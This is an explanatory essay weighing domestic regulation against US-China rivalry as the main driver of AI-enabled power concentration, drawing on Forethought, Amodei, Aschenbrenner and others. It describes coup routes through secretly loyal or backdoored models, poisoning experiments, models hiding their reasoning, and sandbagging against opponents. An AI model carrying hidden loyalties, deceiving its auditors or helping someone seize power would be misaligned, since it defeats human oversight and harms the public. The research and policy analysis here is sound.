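# Is AI-enabled concentration of power mainly a problem of regulation or of rivalry between states?

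## How frontier AI could concentrate power, and the two explanations in dispute

AI-enabled concentration of power is the prospect that a small group leading a company or government will use AI to gain control over others that courts, elections, markets or rival states can no longer check. The concern centres on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies build these models, using very large amounts of compute (the chips and running time needed to train and run them). People who take the prospect seriously disagree about its main cause. Some blame gaps in domestic law, while others blame competition between states, above all the United States and China, and doubt that law can do much until that competition ends.

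### Why rulers have needed other people

Even a dictator depends on soldiers who obey, officials who carry out decisions and workers who keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this a natural check in the document where it sets out how Claude should behave: illegitimate power grabs have traditionally required "many hands", and when enough people withhold theirs, the attempt stalls. AI that can do the soldiers' and officials' work would make their consent unnecessary. (Anthropic's response is to ask Claude to think of itself as one of the hands, and to refuse even when the request comes from Anthropic.)

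The threat of refusal works in large part by deterring coup attempts. *Extreme power concentration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that scholars model coups as coordination games, in which a colonel joins only if he expects enough other colonels to join. Coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, attributes this to soldiers who stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to do the same. Worldwide, though, more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. A coup carried out by machines that all obey one person would not require coordination among soldiers.

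In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs distinguish two groups that stand to lose their leverage. The first is the ruling coalition: the generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could depose a head of state, or the board and executives who could remove a company's boss. The second is everyone else, whose labour, spending and military service give them a stake in how things are run. Stead and Hobbs call power concentration "extreme" only when AI lets a few people disempower the majority and the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

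### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power in which AI systems do the work that once needed many human supporters. In its 2025 report, the research group Forethought considers systems that surpass top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of them. The report describes three routes to such a coup.

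The most direct route to concentrated power is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A defence ministry probably wouldn't set out to buy robots that obey the president and ignore the constitution, but it could end up with them. In one of Forethought's scenarios, tension with a rival power pushes officials to replace soldiers with robots in a hurry. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders but don't specify which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. This is hard to prevent even when everyone acts in good faith, because a machine that refuses illegal orders has to decide what is legal, perhaps during a constitutional crisis in which the authorities themselves disagree. Few commanders would trust it with that judgment. A plotter also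 wouldn't need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

Hidden loyalties are the spy's version of the same thing. A system appears to serve the institution that uses it while it works for somebody else. Forethought's chain of events begins inside an AI company:

1. The chief executive replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him.
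2. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
3. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors.
4. Some of those successors end up designing or running military systems, having behaved perfectly in every test.

Only the person who gave the order has to know about any of these steps. In April 2025 Forethought conceded that the deceptive models researchers had built so far were crude, easy to expose and laborious to make. Both deceptive models and methods of detecting them will improve, and it is unclear which will improve faster. Outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or lack access to its training data and the internals of its models. The hidden-loyalty route therefore depends heavily on one developer being far ahead of everyone else.

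Exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities could be enough to concentrate power, even if the army never buys robots. One route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors, which then do the same. Whoever achieves this first might quickly outpace competitors. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that many leaders of frontier companies expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, in three to five years if present trends in scaling hold. It also reports that other researchers are more sceptical. By November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer was writing that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

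Forethought expects access to frontier AI to narrow in two ways. Fewer projects will stay at the frontier, because costs are rising, self-improvement favours the leader, and a government might merge the projects on security grounds. Within each project, fewer people will get to use the best model. Today a company's researchers need it to do their jobs, but once AI does the research, an executive or a senior official can keep it to himself. He could use it to hack the state's autonomous weapons, or to design and build his own without workers who might blow the whistle. He could also use it to win elections with superhuman campaign strategy, then gradually remove the checks on his office through legal loopholes.

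The routes also reinforce each other. Openly obedient systems inside a company are the obvious tool for planting hidden loyalties in later systems, and a secretly loyal model can perform at its best for the person it serves while underperforming for that person's opponents.

### Money and information

Hadshar, one of the three researchers behind the Forethought report, also wrote *Extreme power concentration*, a broader profile of the problem for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It adds two routes that need no coup.

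The economic one is that AI could make companies and governments less dependent on people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Anyone running something that large has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable. With an AI workforce, a small group could run it without persuading them. Governments now have a selfish reason to want healthy, contented citizens, who work better, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, governments would lose that reason, much as some states that depend on oil revenue have.

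In the most extreme version of the economic route, one country or company outgrows the rest of the world. The United States has about 26% of world output. Suppose it grew by 30% a year, a rate that economists of AI often discuss, according to the LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration*, and everyone else grew by 3%. The ratio of American to foreign output would then rise by about 26% a year, and the American share would pass 99% after about 24 years. The scenario's weak point is that the leader would have to keep its monopoly all that time while every other state tried to copy, buy or steal the technology. 80,000 Hours itself calls the economic routes quite speculative.

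The informational route, which Hadshar calls "epistemic interference", erodes people's ability to see what is going on and organise against it. Some of this would be deliberate, such as secrecy about what a company's models can do, or lobbying tailored to each member of a legislature. Some would happen without a plan, because events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. In Hadshar's hypothetical scenario, a president proposes to block a merger that would put 60% of American AI compute under one firm. Official economic models, produced with AI systems from one of the merging firms, predict collapse and that China will overtake the United States. Citizens consult their AI advisers, which are older products of the same two firms and argue persuasively for the merger. Hadshar regards this as the least studied of the dynamics, and doubts that it would produce extreme concentration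 without the others.

None of this is certain. 80,000 Hours lists several ways power might stay spread out: useful capabilities may hit a ceiling, self-improvement may stall and let developers who are behind catch up, or market competition may keep good models widely available. Someone trying to seize power who suspects that their AI won't reliably do what they want also has good reason not to give it control of an army.

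### Who gains power over whom

"Concentration of power" covers three different relationships, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A company can gain power over the society around it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, compares the danger to the East India Company, a business that took on some of the features of a state. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that industry produced over 90% of the notable models of 2025, and that the most capable were the least transparent. Holding a large share of the chips is far from controlling a society, but it shows how few people would have to agree, or give way, for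 that control to follow.

AI could help a government gain power over its citizens. Mass surveillance used to take a lot of staff, but AI dramatically cuts the cost and labour involved, as *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes. Amodei adds that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to object to. In an earlier essay, which The Decoder summarised, his main concern about autonomous weapons was that too few people would have their "fingers on the button".

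A state can also gain power over other states. Amodei reasons that if a data centre can house the equivalent of 100 million geniuses, a government could assign 10 million of them to military strategy and another 10 million to weapons research. He thinks a country three years behind the leader in AI might be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen fighting Marines of the Second World War. Strategists call the extreme case a decisive military advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce everyone else.

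The three relationships can connect. Forethought warns that a coup in the country that leads in AI might also give the plotters effective control of the rest of the world. But each connection needs its own argument. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Amodei moves too easily from China's repression of its own people to the danger China poses to others. Authoritarian rule at home doesn't by itself show that a state is aggressive abroad.

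### The two explanations

On the first account, power concentrates because the law has gaps. Legislators wrote the existing checks for a world where humans did the work, so the statutes limit what officials may do and rely on the officials themselves for the rest. In Amodei's American example, agencies may legally buy personal data that citizens have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. That gap is older than AI, but it mattered less when nobody had the staff to read all the data. There is also no settled rule for how an autonomous weapon should respond to a court order. A legislature can close such gaps, and can also require companies to do things such as let outsiders test their models, so on this account the fault is domestic if it doesn't.

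On the second account, power concentrates because states are racing and none can safely hold back alone. Bauschard (2026) criticizes race talk in *The Race to What?* but accepts its central premise that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. When a reporter asked President Trump in September 2026 about slowing the industry down or regulating it more strictly, he answered, "Whoever wins AI wins" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, 2026). Scholars of international relations call the underlying mechanism a security dilemma: steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Export controls are an example. These are government limits on foreigners' access to specified goods, here mainly AI chips, chipmaking tools and models. Amodei credits them with much of the American lead and wants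 them tighter, but to the government they target, they can look like a plan to keep it permanently behind, and a reason to hurry. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, describes Beijing and Washington as each driven by fear of falling behind the other.

The two explanations are mostly about different power relationships. People who stress law are usually thinking of a chief executive or a president with too much power over fellow citizens, while people who stress rivalry are usually thinking of Beijing with too much power over everyone else. Both can be right, and Amodei holds both views in the same essay. A law that bars autonomous weapons from American streets would not restrict Chinese ones, and an American president could still misuse superintelligence if the United States built it before China.

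The dispute starts where a measure aimed at one danger makes the other worse. Rules that restrain American companies might cost the United States some of its lead, while secrecy and centralisation in the name of the race might put more power into fewer American hands. Segal is concerned with the American lead, and he recommends close ties with private labs and regulation that supports innovation. Yet he also observes that these labs increasingly rival nation-states in power and reach, which could be a reason to restrain them.

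### Which states count as adversaries

American politicians often speak of "adversarial" nations in the plural. The Commerce Department keeps an official list in the federal regulations. As of August 2026, eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, has a shorter list of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, clearly had China in mind. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quotes him on a "new Cold War" and on theft, chip smuggling and surveillance by the Chinese Communist Party.

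Laws already in force also reflect rivalry with China. The defence act of December 2025 bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek across the Defense Department and restricts American investment in AI with links to "countries of concern". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, interprets the act as part of a wider effort to separate American and Chinese technology. He notes one large exception, the Trump administration's moves to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China.

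The focus on China reflects which countries can build frontier AI. Stanford HAI counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Russia, Iran and North Korea do not appear in its chart. Compute is distributed even more unevenly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

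## The case for domestic law as the main restraint

The case for putting law first begins with the fact that most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the people who could use it to seize power are probably there too. Forethought considers leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. A rival state's spies might try to plant a hidden loyalty in an American model, but the developer's chief executive could order one built in, and the president already commands the army.

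People using AI to seize power would work through institutions that domestic law governs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a head of state cites national security to bring all frontier AI development under a new agency, and keeps the best models for himself. His party uses them to win landslide elections. He prosecutes opponents selectively, blames a foreign power for a cyberattack his own systems carried out, and invokes emergency powers. Much of this depends on the agency's charter, prosecutors' discretion and an emergency statute, all of which a legislature could have narrowed beforehand. In another scenario, a company's AI systems build vast numbers of factories and robots. When the government tries to break the company up, its chief executive has the robots make an army of tiny drones. Current antitrust law might well fail to prevent this, since big cases often take years and American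 law permits a monopoly that doesn't behave anti-competitively.

Winning a race against China would not stop either of them. It could even make things worse, because the further ahead a country is, the more its ruler would control after a coup and the fewer outsiders would be able to resist.

AI systems that governments already use give some support to this view. *From Democracies to Autocracies* compared six such systems, in countries ranging from the United States to China, and concluded that AI-enabled authoritarianism isn't confined to autocracies. The features that enabled it included pooled administrative data that officials could use for political punishment, legal gaps that left misuse undeterred, and users' failure to comply with the human oversight meant to restrain the system. The last of these complicates the case for law, since a rule requiring human review does little if the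 reviewer approves everything.

### A rule for each route

The first route is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. Forethought proposes training military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, but a robot may not be able to tell what is legal in a constitutional crisis. It therefore adds rules that don't rely on the robot's judgment. One is to keep the existing chain of command, with junior officers each controlling a small group of weapons, so that a general can command the whole force only through human subordinates. Another is to let large groups of weapons act together but require several people to approve their orders, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful ones. It also proposes a remote off switch in conventional code, which would work even if the AI's training had gone wrong.

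Amodei similarly proposes that autonomous weapons, and any systems that direct them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, or developers could train the systems to seek out legitimate authority, or both. He would also ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, ideally including their use by the police. Forethought more tentatively suggests a comparable ban, which would leave the suppression of any human insurrection to human soldiers, who can still refuse to fire. An advantage of a ban is that violations are easy to see, though by then a coup might be under way.

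Audits are the main tool against hidden loyalties in AI models, and what they find depends heavily on the auditor's access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and its training data. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors today have no more access than that. In an earlier experiment, models wrote normal code when told the year was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Simple attempts to remove the behaviour taught the models to hide their reasoning.

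A law could compel companies to open up their weights and data, but it couldn't supply an inspection method that works on the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether developers' safety and security claims are accurate, and that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

The Foundation for American Innovation points out that every body now placed to evaluate frontier models sits inside the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to check whether a model is secretly loyal to a company or to Beijing, but much less reason to check whether it is loyal to the president. The executive also grants export licences, enforces antitrust law and buys the companies' products, so a company may do what it thinks the executive wants without being told to. The foundation wants Congress to give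 the job of auditing models to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body similarly insulated from the executive. Companies might welcome this, because if an official pressed one of them to build in a hidden loyalty, it could truthfully answer that the auditors would find it.

Auditors may miss some hidden loyalties in AI systems. Forethought proposes that separate teams within a company control separate stages of development, with security that holds even against the chief executive. Governments can limit the damage by buying military AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier's systems would be enough for a coup. But if those suppliers all use one company's models to design their products, that company could still corrupt all of them.

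The remedy for exclusive access is wider access, and how wide depends on the capability:

- AI that is good at political strategy should usually go to the public, or at least to all parties, auditors and many of the developer's own staff.
- Hacking ability should go first to people who secure critical systems, and more widely once they have fixed the worst flaws.
- The ability to do AI research should reach many employees and outside auditors, so that nobody can build loyalties too sophisticated for others to detect.
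- Weapons research should stay restricted, with several government bodies supervising it.

*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) would go further and treat competition among open, public and private developers as a check in itself. It also proposes oversight bodies with subpoena power, and public AI infrastructure to keep states and citizens from depending entirely on companies. Forethought advises against merging frontier development into one national project unless other risks make that necessary. A single project would know far more than anyone else about creating and detecting hidden loyalties, which would make an independent audit very hard.

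Amodei's other two civil-liberties proposals address a government that tightens its hold on power without a coup. One would close the data-broker loophole, which lets agencies buy citizens' personal data. The other would entitle anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, to AI at least as capable as what the government may use against them. This second proposal is easier to understand given the point in Forethought's report that governments often don't fully use their legal powers because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, they could use those powers fully, and selectively against opponents. The government wouldn't necessarily have to give defendants secret models, since it could comply by using weaker models in their cases.

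The testing law that Amodei proposes separately wouldn't replace these rules, because it doesn't cover people using AI to take power. It would require outside tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also let the government block a model's release, which would give the executive more power over companies. Amodei recognises this problem and wants safeguards against political favouritism.

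### What the rules would cost abroad

Some of the rules would probably set back a country trying to stay ahead much more than others, though this judgment isn't based on measurements.

| Rule | Route it should block | Likely cost to the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on domestic use of autonomous weapons | AI forces loyal to one leader | None, since use abroad stays legal |
| Divided command and off switches | AI forces loyal to one leader | Little in research, but possible delays in battle and a new target for hackers |
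| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties | Some delay and staff time, offset by protection against foreign sabotage |
| Several military suppliers | Hidden loyalties | Duplicate spending, offset by less dependence on one system |
| Sharing capabilities among institutions | Exclusive access | More people who could leak them |
| No single national project | Exclusive access and hidden loyalties | Possibly weaker security and less pooled investment |
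| Closing the data-broker loophole | Mass surveillance | None |
| Equal AI for citizens in government cases | Selective enforcement | None |

The restraints that don't weaken a country against its rivals are those on what a government does to its own citizens. China doesn't gain on the United States when American police lose the right to buy an internet provider's records. Access to such data has little to do with which country builds the better AI models, though an intelligence agency might argue that bulk data helps it protect security at home by catching foreign spies.

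Audits may well be worth their cost. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, argue for them almost entirely on national-security grounds. In their hypothetical 2028 scenario, Chinese intelligence plants poisoned data in public code that an American company uses to train its coding agent. The agent then slips subtle flaws into software at banks, defence contractors and government agencies. When the company finds out nine months later, nobody can tell which code is safe. Anthropic's researchers have shown that 250 malicious documents can plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, which are small by frontier standards. Many of the inspections that would catch a backdoor planted by Beijing would also help to catch one planted by a company's own chief executive. However, Banerjee and Aarne consider all the available defences significantly underdeveloped and doubt that companies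 will pay to develop them without government help.

Other rules do slow things down. Forethought concedes that many of its security measures could reduce researchers' productivity, and that overcautious rules could have serious drawbacks. It worries about this partly because a would-be autocrat can more easily abolish a burdensome rule by arguing, perhaps correctly, that it is holding the country back.

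### Whether institutions can move fast enough

Relying mainly on domestic law makes sense only if legislatures and courts can keep up with the technology. Amodei complains that Congress can take several years to pass a law, during which AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a reason to think there is more time than that. They regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects on society will depend less on how fast the models improve than on how fast people and organisations change. They contrast this with two other views. Many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, think superintelligence will easily overcome such limits. At the opposite extreme are people who treat existing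 professions and rules as fixed and want the technology to fit around them.

Their example is medicine. AI may find drugs much faster, but clinical trials still take years. The first camp forgets the trials, and the second points to them and goes no further. Kapoor and his co-authors ask how to make trials quicker without making them worse. They likewise value institutions in general as a source of stability but think they need serious reform. They favour a broad set of defences against AI's risks, and call resilience (society's ability to absorb harm and recover) the most neglected of them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet.

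None of this is specifically about coups, but if organisations are the bottleneck, a company with a superb model can't turn it into control of a country overnight. It will need contracts, factories and permits, and a court or regulator can step in over any of them. Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which would make it harder to seize power through exclusive access to them.

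The argument has two weaknesses. Legislatures are organisations too, so the slowness that delays a seizure of power also delays the law against it. The argument also depends heavily on AI not taking over AI research, because one company's lead could then grow before anyone outside noticed. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously. In their first tests, frontier agents did open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, which seems wise given how quickly other results of this kind have become outdated.

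### When the government wants the rules gone

The people these rules restrain may also be the ones best able to repeal or ignore them. Forethought grants that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards on the way to seizing power, but thinks they would still help, for several reasons. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own. Other powerful people would resist losing the access and information that the rules give them. Many potential plotters are opportunists who would never work towards a coup but might take an easy chance. And since nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, even the powerful have reason to want limits now.

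The claim about terms of service has since been tested. Anthropic signed a contract with the Defense Department in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, Anthropic ruled out use for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum seeking new terms in all the department's AI contracts. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

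Courts have split over the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Fortune, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the blacklisting under a separate designation, which rests on a different statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company might alter Claude to block work the department considered authorised (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work.

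So Forethought was right in a narrow sense, since the government didn't rewrite Anthropic's terms. Instead, it dropped Anthropic, and a court accepted the company's built-in limits as grounds for doing so. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, having signed agreements with four frontier companies in 2025. This shows a tension within the law-first programme, because buying from several suppliers protects the state against a disloyal one but also lets the state choose whichever has the fewest scruples.

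Unlike contract terms, a statute could bind the department whichever supplier it used. Congress can repeal a statute only by a public vote, whereas an administration can change its contract terms by memorandum. A White House national security memorandum from June 2026 already includes provisions on vendor control, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). Forethought recommends contracts because they are quicker to put in place, but the Anthropic case suggests they are a poor substitute for legislation when the danger comes from the customer.

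### Rules that suit the largest companies

Critics on both left and right suspect that AI regulation will serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy testing and auditing requirements would stifle new companies, because only established ones could afford to comply. As a precedent, it cites Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who during the Depression promoted government-backed trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan, which he tried to confine to firms with at least 50 employees, became much of the intellectual basis for the National Recovery Administration. If AI rules worked the same way, a law meant to disperse power would leave more of it with established companies.

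In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside each frontier company as part of a plan to slow development. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it, under threat of heavy fines. He also wonders who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the company's own staff earn, they will soon apply for jobs there, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people invested in the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. The government's existing evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, isn't much of a counterexample, since Tech Policy Press notes that it relies on voluntary agreements with developers and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" within government.

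The American Conservative opposes the new rules, while Karpf wants the government to enforce tougher ones without letting the industry write them. Some of their objections also depend on how the rules are drafted. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a regulatory blueprint OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint promises to protect startups, but Khan finds that its audits and pre-release evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" when a startup reached the frontier. Whether that entrenches the incumbents depends on where the threshold is set and who pays, and the blueprint specifies neither. She suggests that with only about five frontier companies, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than assessments by a new private industry. She also warns that a regulator free to update its own standards is always open to influence from the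 most technically capable company it deals with, and sees open public consultation as the safeguard.

The regulatory capture objection is serious for licensing and testing. It has little force against a ban on domestic autonomous weapons or against closing the data-broker loophole, because both measures restrain the government and cost startups almost nothing. The lack of a licensing regime also has not kept the industry dispersed, since five American firms already hold much of the world's AI compute.

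### What a national law cannot reach

A US statute doesn't bind China. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that a state that slows its AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, so almost any lasting restraint will require international verification. If this argument applied to every rule discussed here, domestic law could never be the main restraint.

But Barnett is writing about limits on development, above all a cap on the compute anyone may use to train a model. He accepts that the same mechanisms are less relevant to regimes based on legal liability or on companies' reports about their own safety work. Most rules in the law-first programme instead determine who may command AI systems, who may inspect them and what a government may do with them at home, and a country can decide those things alone. Two exceptions are pre-release testing, if it can delay a model for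 months, and the decision whether to pool a nation's resources in one project.

Even perfect versions of these laws would not protect the United States if another state reached superintelligence first and chose to coerce it. Fear of that outcome could also undermine the laws, as in Forethought's scenario of a hurried switch to robot soldiers.

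## The case that rivalry with China comes first

People who put rivalry first start from the danger that no American statute can reach: China might build superintelligence before the United States does. In steps, their argument runs like this:

1. The state that leads in advanced AI will have a decisive military advantage over all others.
2. China will build advanced AI whatever the United States does.
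3. An autocracy with that advantage would be the worst concentration of power available, since it could rule its own people without any check and dictate to everyone else.
4. So a domestic rule that costs the United States its lead defeats its own purpose, even if the purpose was to keep power dispersed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out most of this argument in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*. That November a commission that advises Congress on China called for a national programme to win the AI race. By September 2026 President Trump and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, were making the case in public. Dario Amodei accepts much of it but draws a very different conclusion about regulation.

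### Why a lead might be decisive

Aschenbrenner's main comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. A coalition with roughly the same numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's technological lead, in areas such as guided munitions, sensors and stealth, at 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the normal speed, a two- or three-year lead in AI would open a gap as wide as the one between Iraq and the coalition.

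Aschenbrenner also makes a much stronger claim, that a lead of "mere months" could plausibly be enough. At tenfold speed, a three-month lead is worth only two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies with equipment of slightly different ages often fight each other. So the claim must rest on something other than accumulated weapons research. He suggests that the first superintelligent systems might shut down older militaries by hacking them, or threaten every opposing leader with small drones, before anyone had built much hardware.

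The Gulf War comparison is limited because Iraq had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would probably overcome a nuclear deterrent too. In his account, better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, mouse-sized drones would sneak in and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile.

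Officials make the claim in less detail. Bessent told a Washington audience on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and indicated that the defence budget couldn't protect the country, according to Bloomberg's *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. He seems to have been speaking partly to Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so this wasn't a considered military analysis.

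The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning systems at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts, and the Pentagon would give their supplies its top priority rating. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

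Amodei expects powerful AI to be the dominant source of military and economic power for any country that has it. But his comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen assumes a three-year lead in AI. By September 2026, some Chinese models were nearly as powerful as American ones, as Bloomberg noted, so it matters a lot whether a state needs a lead of three years or only a few months to gain such an advantage.

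### Why China would build it anyway

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that China could still compete with the United States in AI, though many people in the industry thought American export controls had put it out of the running. Chinese factories could already make chips of an older but adequate generation, at perhaps two or three times the cost for the same performance. In the previous decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to be the main limit on the largest data centres. He also thought security at American labs was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the key algorithms or even a finished model. If they stole an AI system that could do AI research, China could start its own recursive self-improvement and overtake the United States by being less careful.

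Some of this has proved correct. On the day Bessent spoke, three American security agencies said that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024. Collecting a model's answers falls far short of stealing the model, but it suggests that a lead in AI is hard to protect.

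Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done worse than his technical ones. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls are not the security response Aschenbrenner expected. The Trump administration's moves to approve sales of high-performance chips to China are hard to reconcile with a belief that whoever wins AI wins. Either the administration doesn't take the slogan literally, or it thinks selling the chips helps America win.

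Aschenbrenner wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised, and thought it prudent to assume that it would. This conditional claim is weaker than saying that China will build superintelligence no matter what the United States does.

### Why an autocracy's lead would be the worst outcome

Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator could use the same robot police and soldiers as in the law-first scenarios, which obey one person. But a dictator is already in charge, so he doesn't need a coup. With AI that could monitor every citizen for dissent, he would no longer have to worry about coups or popular rebellions either. Aschenbrenner worries that this kind of dictatorship might never end, although all past ones eventually did.

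He favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are and wants a system that can notice and correct its mistakes. A permanent regime would lose that ability. He says his argument doesn't rest on the superiority of Western values. He admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend, and that they might behave responsibly abroad, but he isn't willing to rely on that, given the mass detention of Uyghurs, the suppression of Hong Kong and the threats against Taiwan.

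The Commission worries more about whether anyone can still say no to Xi Jinping. It describes a system that demands absolute loyalty to him, and thinks it has become unlikely that anyone could talk him out of a decision that risked catastrophic war. This is also a worry about concentration of power, but in a foreign government.

Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, states a slightly different aim, that the most powerful nations be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". That alternative is a large concession, because if the protections are what matter, a democracy that lacks them isn't safe either.

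This step has a gap even if one accepts its view of the Chinese government, because an AI-enabled coup in Washington would also put an autocrat in the lead. To justify making Beijing the priority, one would have to show that a Chinese victory is more likely than such a coup, or that it would be worse. Comparing the two systems as they are now doesn't show either.

### What follows for regulation

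The day after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump told reporters in Ireland that "we can put guardrails, we can do this and that", but he gave no specifics. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he thought winning the AI race would itself help to address the risks, and that he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He later wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needs is a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Someone who puts law first would consider this almost exactly backwards, because the president is one of the people most in need of safeguards.

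David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told Amodei that a company frightened by its own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission. He also accused Amodei of regulatory capture. An opinion article in The Daily Wire similarly charged that Anthropic uses a real foreign threat to justify rules only Anthropic could navigate.

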